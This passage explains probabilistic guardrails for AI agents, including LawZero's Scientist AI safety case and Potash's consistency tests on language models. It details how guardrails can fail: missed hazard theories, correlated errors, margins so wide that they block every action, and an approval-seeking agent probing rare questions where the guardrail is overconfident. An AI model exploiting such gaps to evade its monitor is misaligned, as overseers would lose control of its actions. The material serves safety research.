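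The guardrail can instead search for a cautious theory by sampling theories in proportion to P(τ | D) h(τ). In the worked example, if the other theories give the action a harm probability of 0.1% instead of zero, about 95% of these samples would be the dangerous theory, compared with 2% of samples from the posterior. The guardrail needs to find only one sufficiently plausible dangerous theory to block an action, which is easier than finding them all. But it must repeat the search for every action, and a search that finds nothing may have started in the wrong place. A complete theory of the world may also be too large to search over. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

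To limit overcaution, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Safe demonstrations count against theories under which those actions are dangerous. This reduces false alarms, but it cannot add a theory that predicts harm if the sampler has missed it.

A conservative correction lowers the threshold to allow for errors in the estimate. If the threshold is 1% and the estimates are accurate to within half a percentage point, the guardrail should block anything above 0.5%. But in the worked example, missing the theory lowers the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the threshold itself, so a guardrail with a margin wide enough to cover that error would block every action.

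### LawZero's safety case

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, partly to serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero's most detailed argument for safety is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

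In this design, a neural network called the Predictor approximates posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. A second component, the Explainer, can propose a small set of possible explanations, and the Predictor then averages over them. If someone has made a claim that bears on the question, the Explainer must consider whether the claim is true. No such rule covers a hazard that nobody has mentioned, so the Explainer could fail to propose it.

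The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. On this scale, raising the probability of harm from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ counts about as much as raising it from 9% to 50%. The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe option. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also warn that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger risk, as in the bandit. They leave for future work the rules for dividing a total risk budget among releases.

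Their safety theorem concerns hidden goals. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines, but the bound is useful only if C and R are small. The researchers argue that they are small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers and because serious harm would require many coordinated misjudgements. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

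They imagine a mental-health chatbot that causes severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given misjudgement and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a missed theory is an obvious way for errors to be dependent, because a Predictor that overlooks one mechanism of harm may misjudge every exchange in which that mechanism operates. If a single oversight, present in 1% of Predictors, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%.

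LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small, and adds that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues are more cautious. They exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also leave designers to define harm, and say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

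To handle errors in approximating the posterior, they recommend using conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. They also suggest building an explicit estimator of the error so that the threshold can adapt. They expect that, with enough training, the Predictor will be confidently wrong about a vanishing share of the questions it receives, where "wrong" means that the exact posterior does not support its confidence. This is an average over questions, and they accept that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions. An agent searching for approval would look for exactly those questions, and the safety argument excludes adversarial queries.

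*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models give consistent probabilities without this training. Potash asked each model directly for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probability of each hidden explanation and of the event given that explanation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and the average over explanations differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies of about 0.3 in log-odds, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. An error of that size would turn a 1% risk into about 1.3%. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat a large inconsistency as a warning without knowing the right answer.

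Potash used only questions with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the results are not evidence about rare harms. He also gave the models the list of possible explanations, whereas a guardrail has to produce its own. If it omits the same explanation from both calculations, the two answers can agree perfectly and both be far too low.
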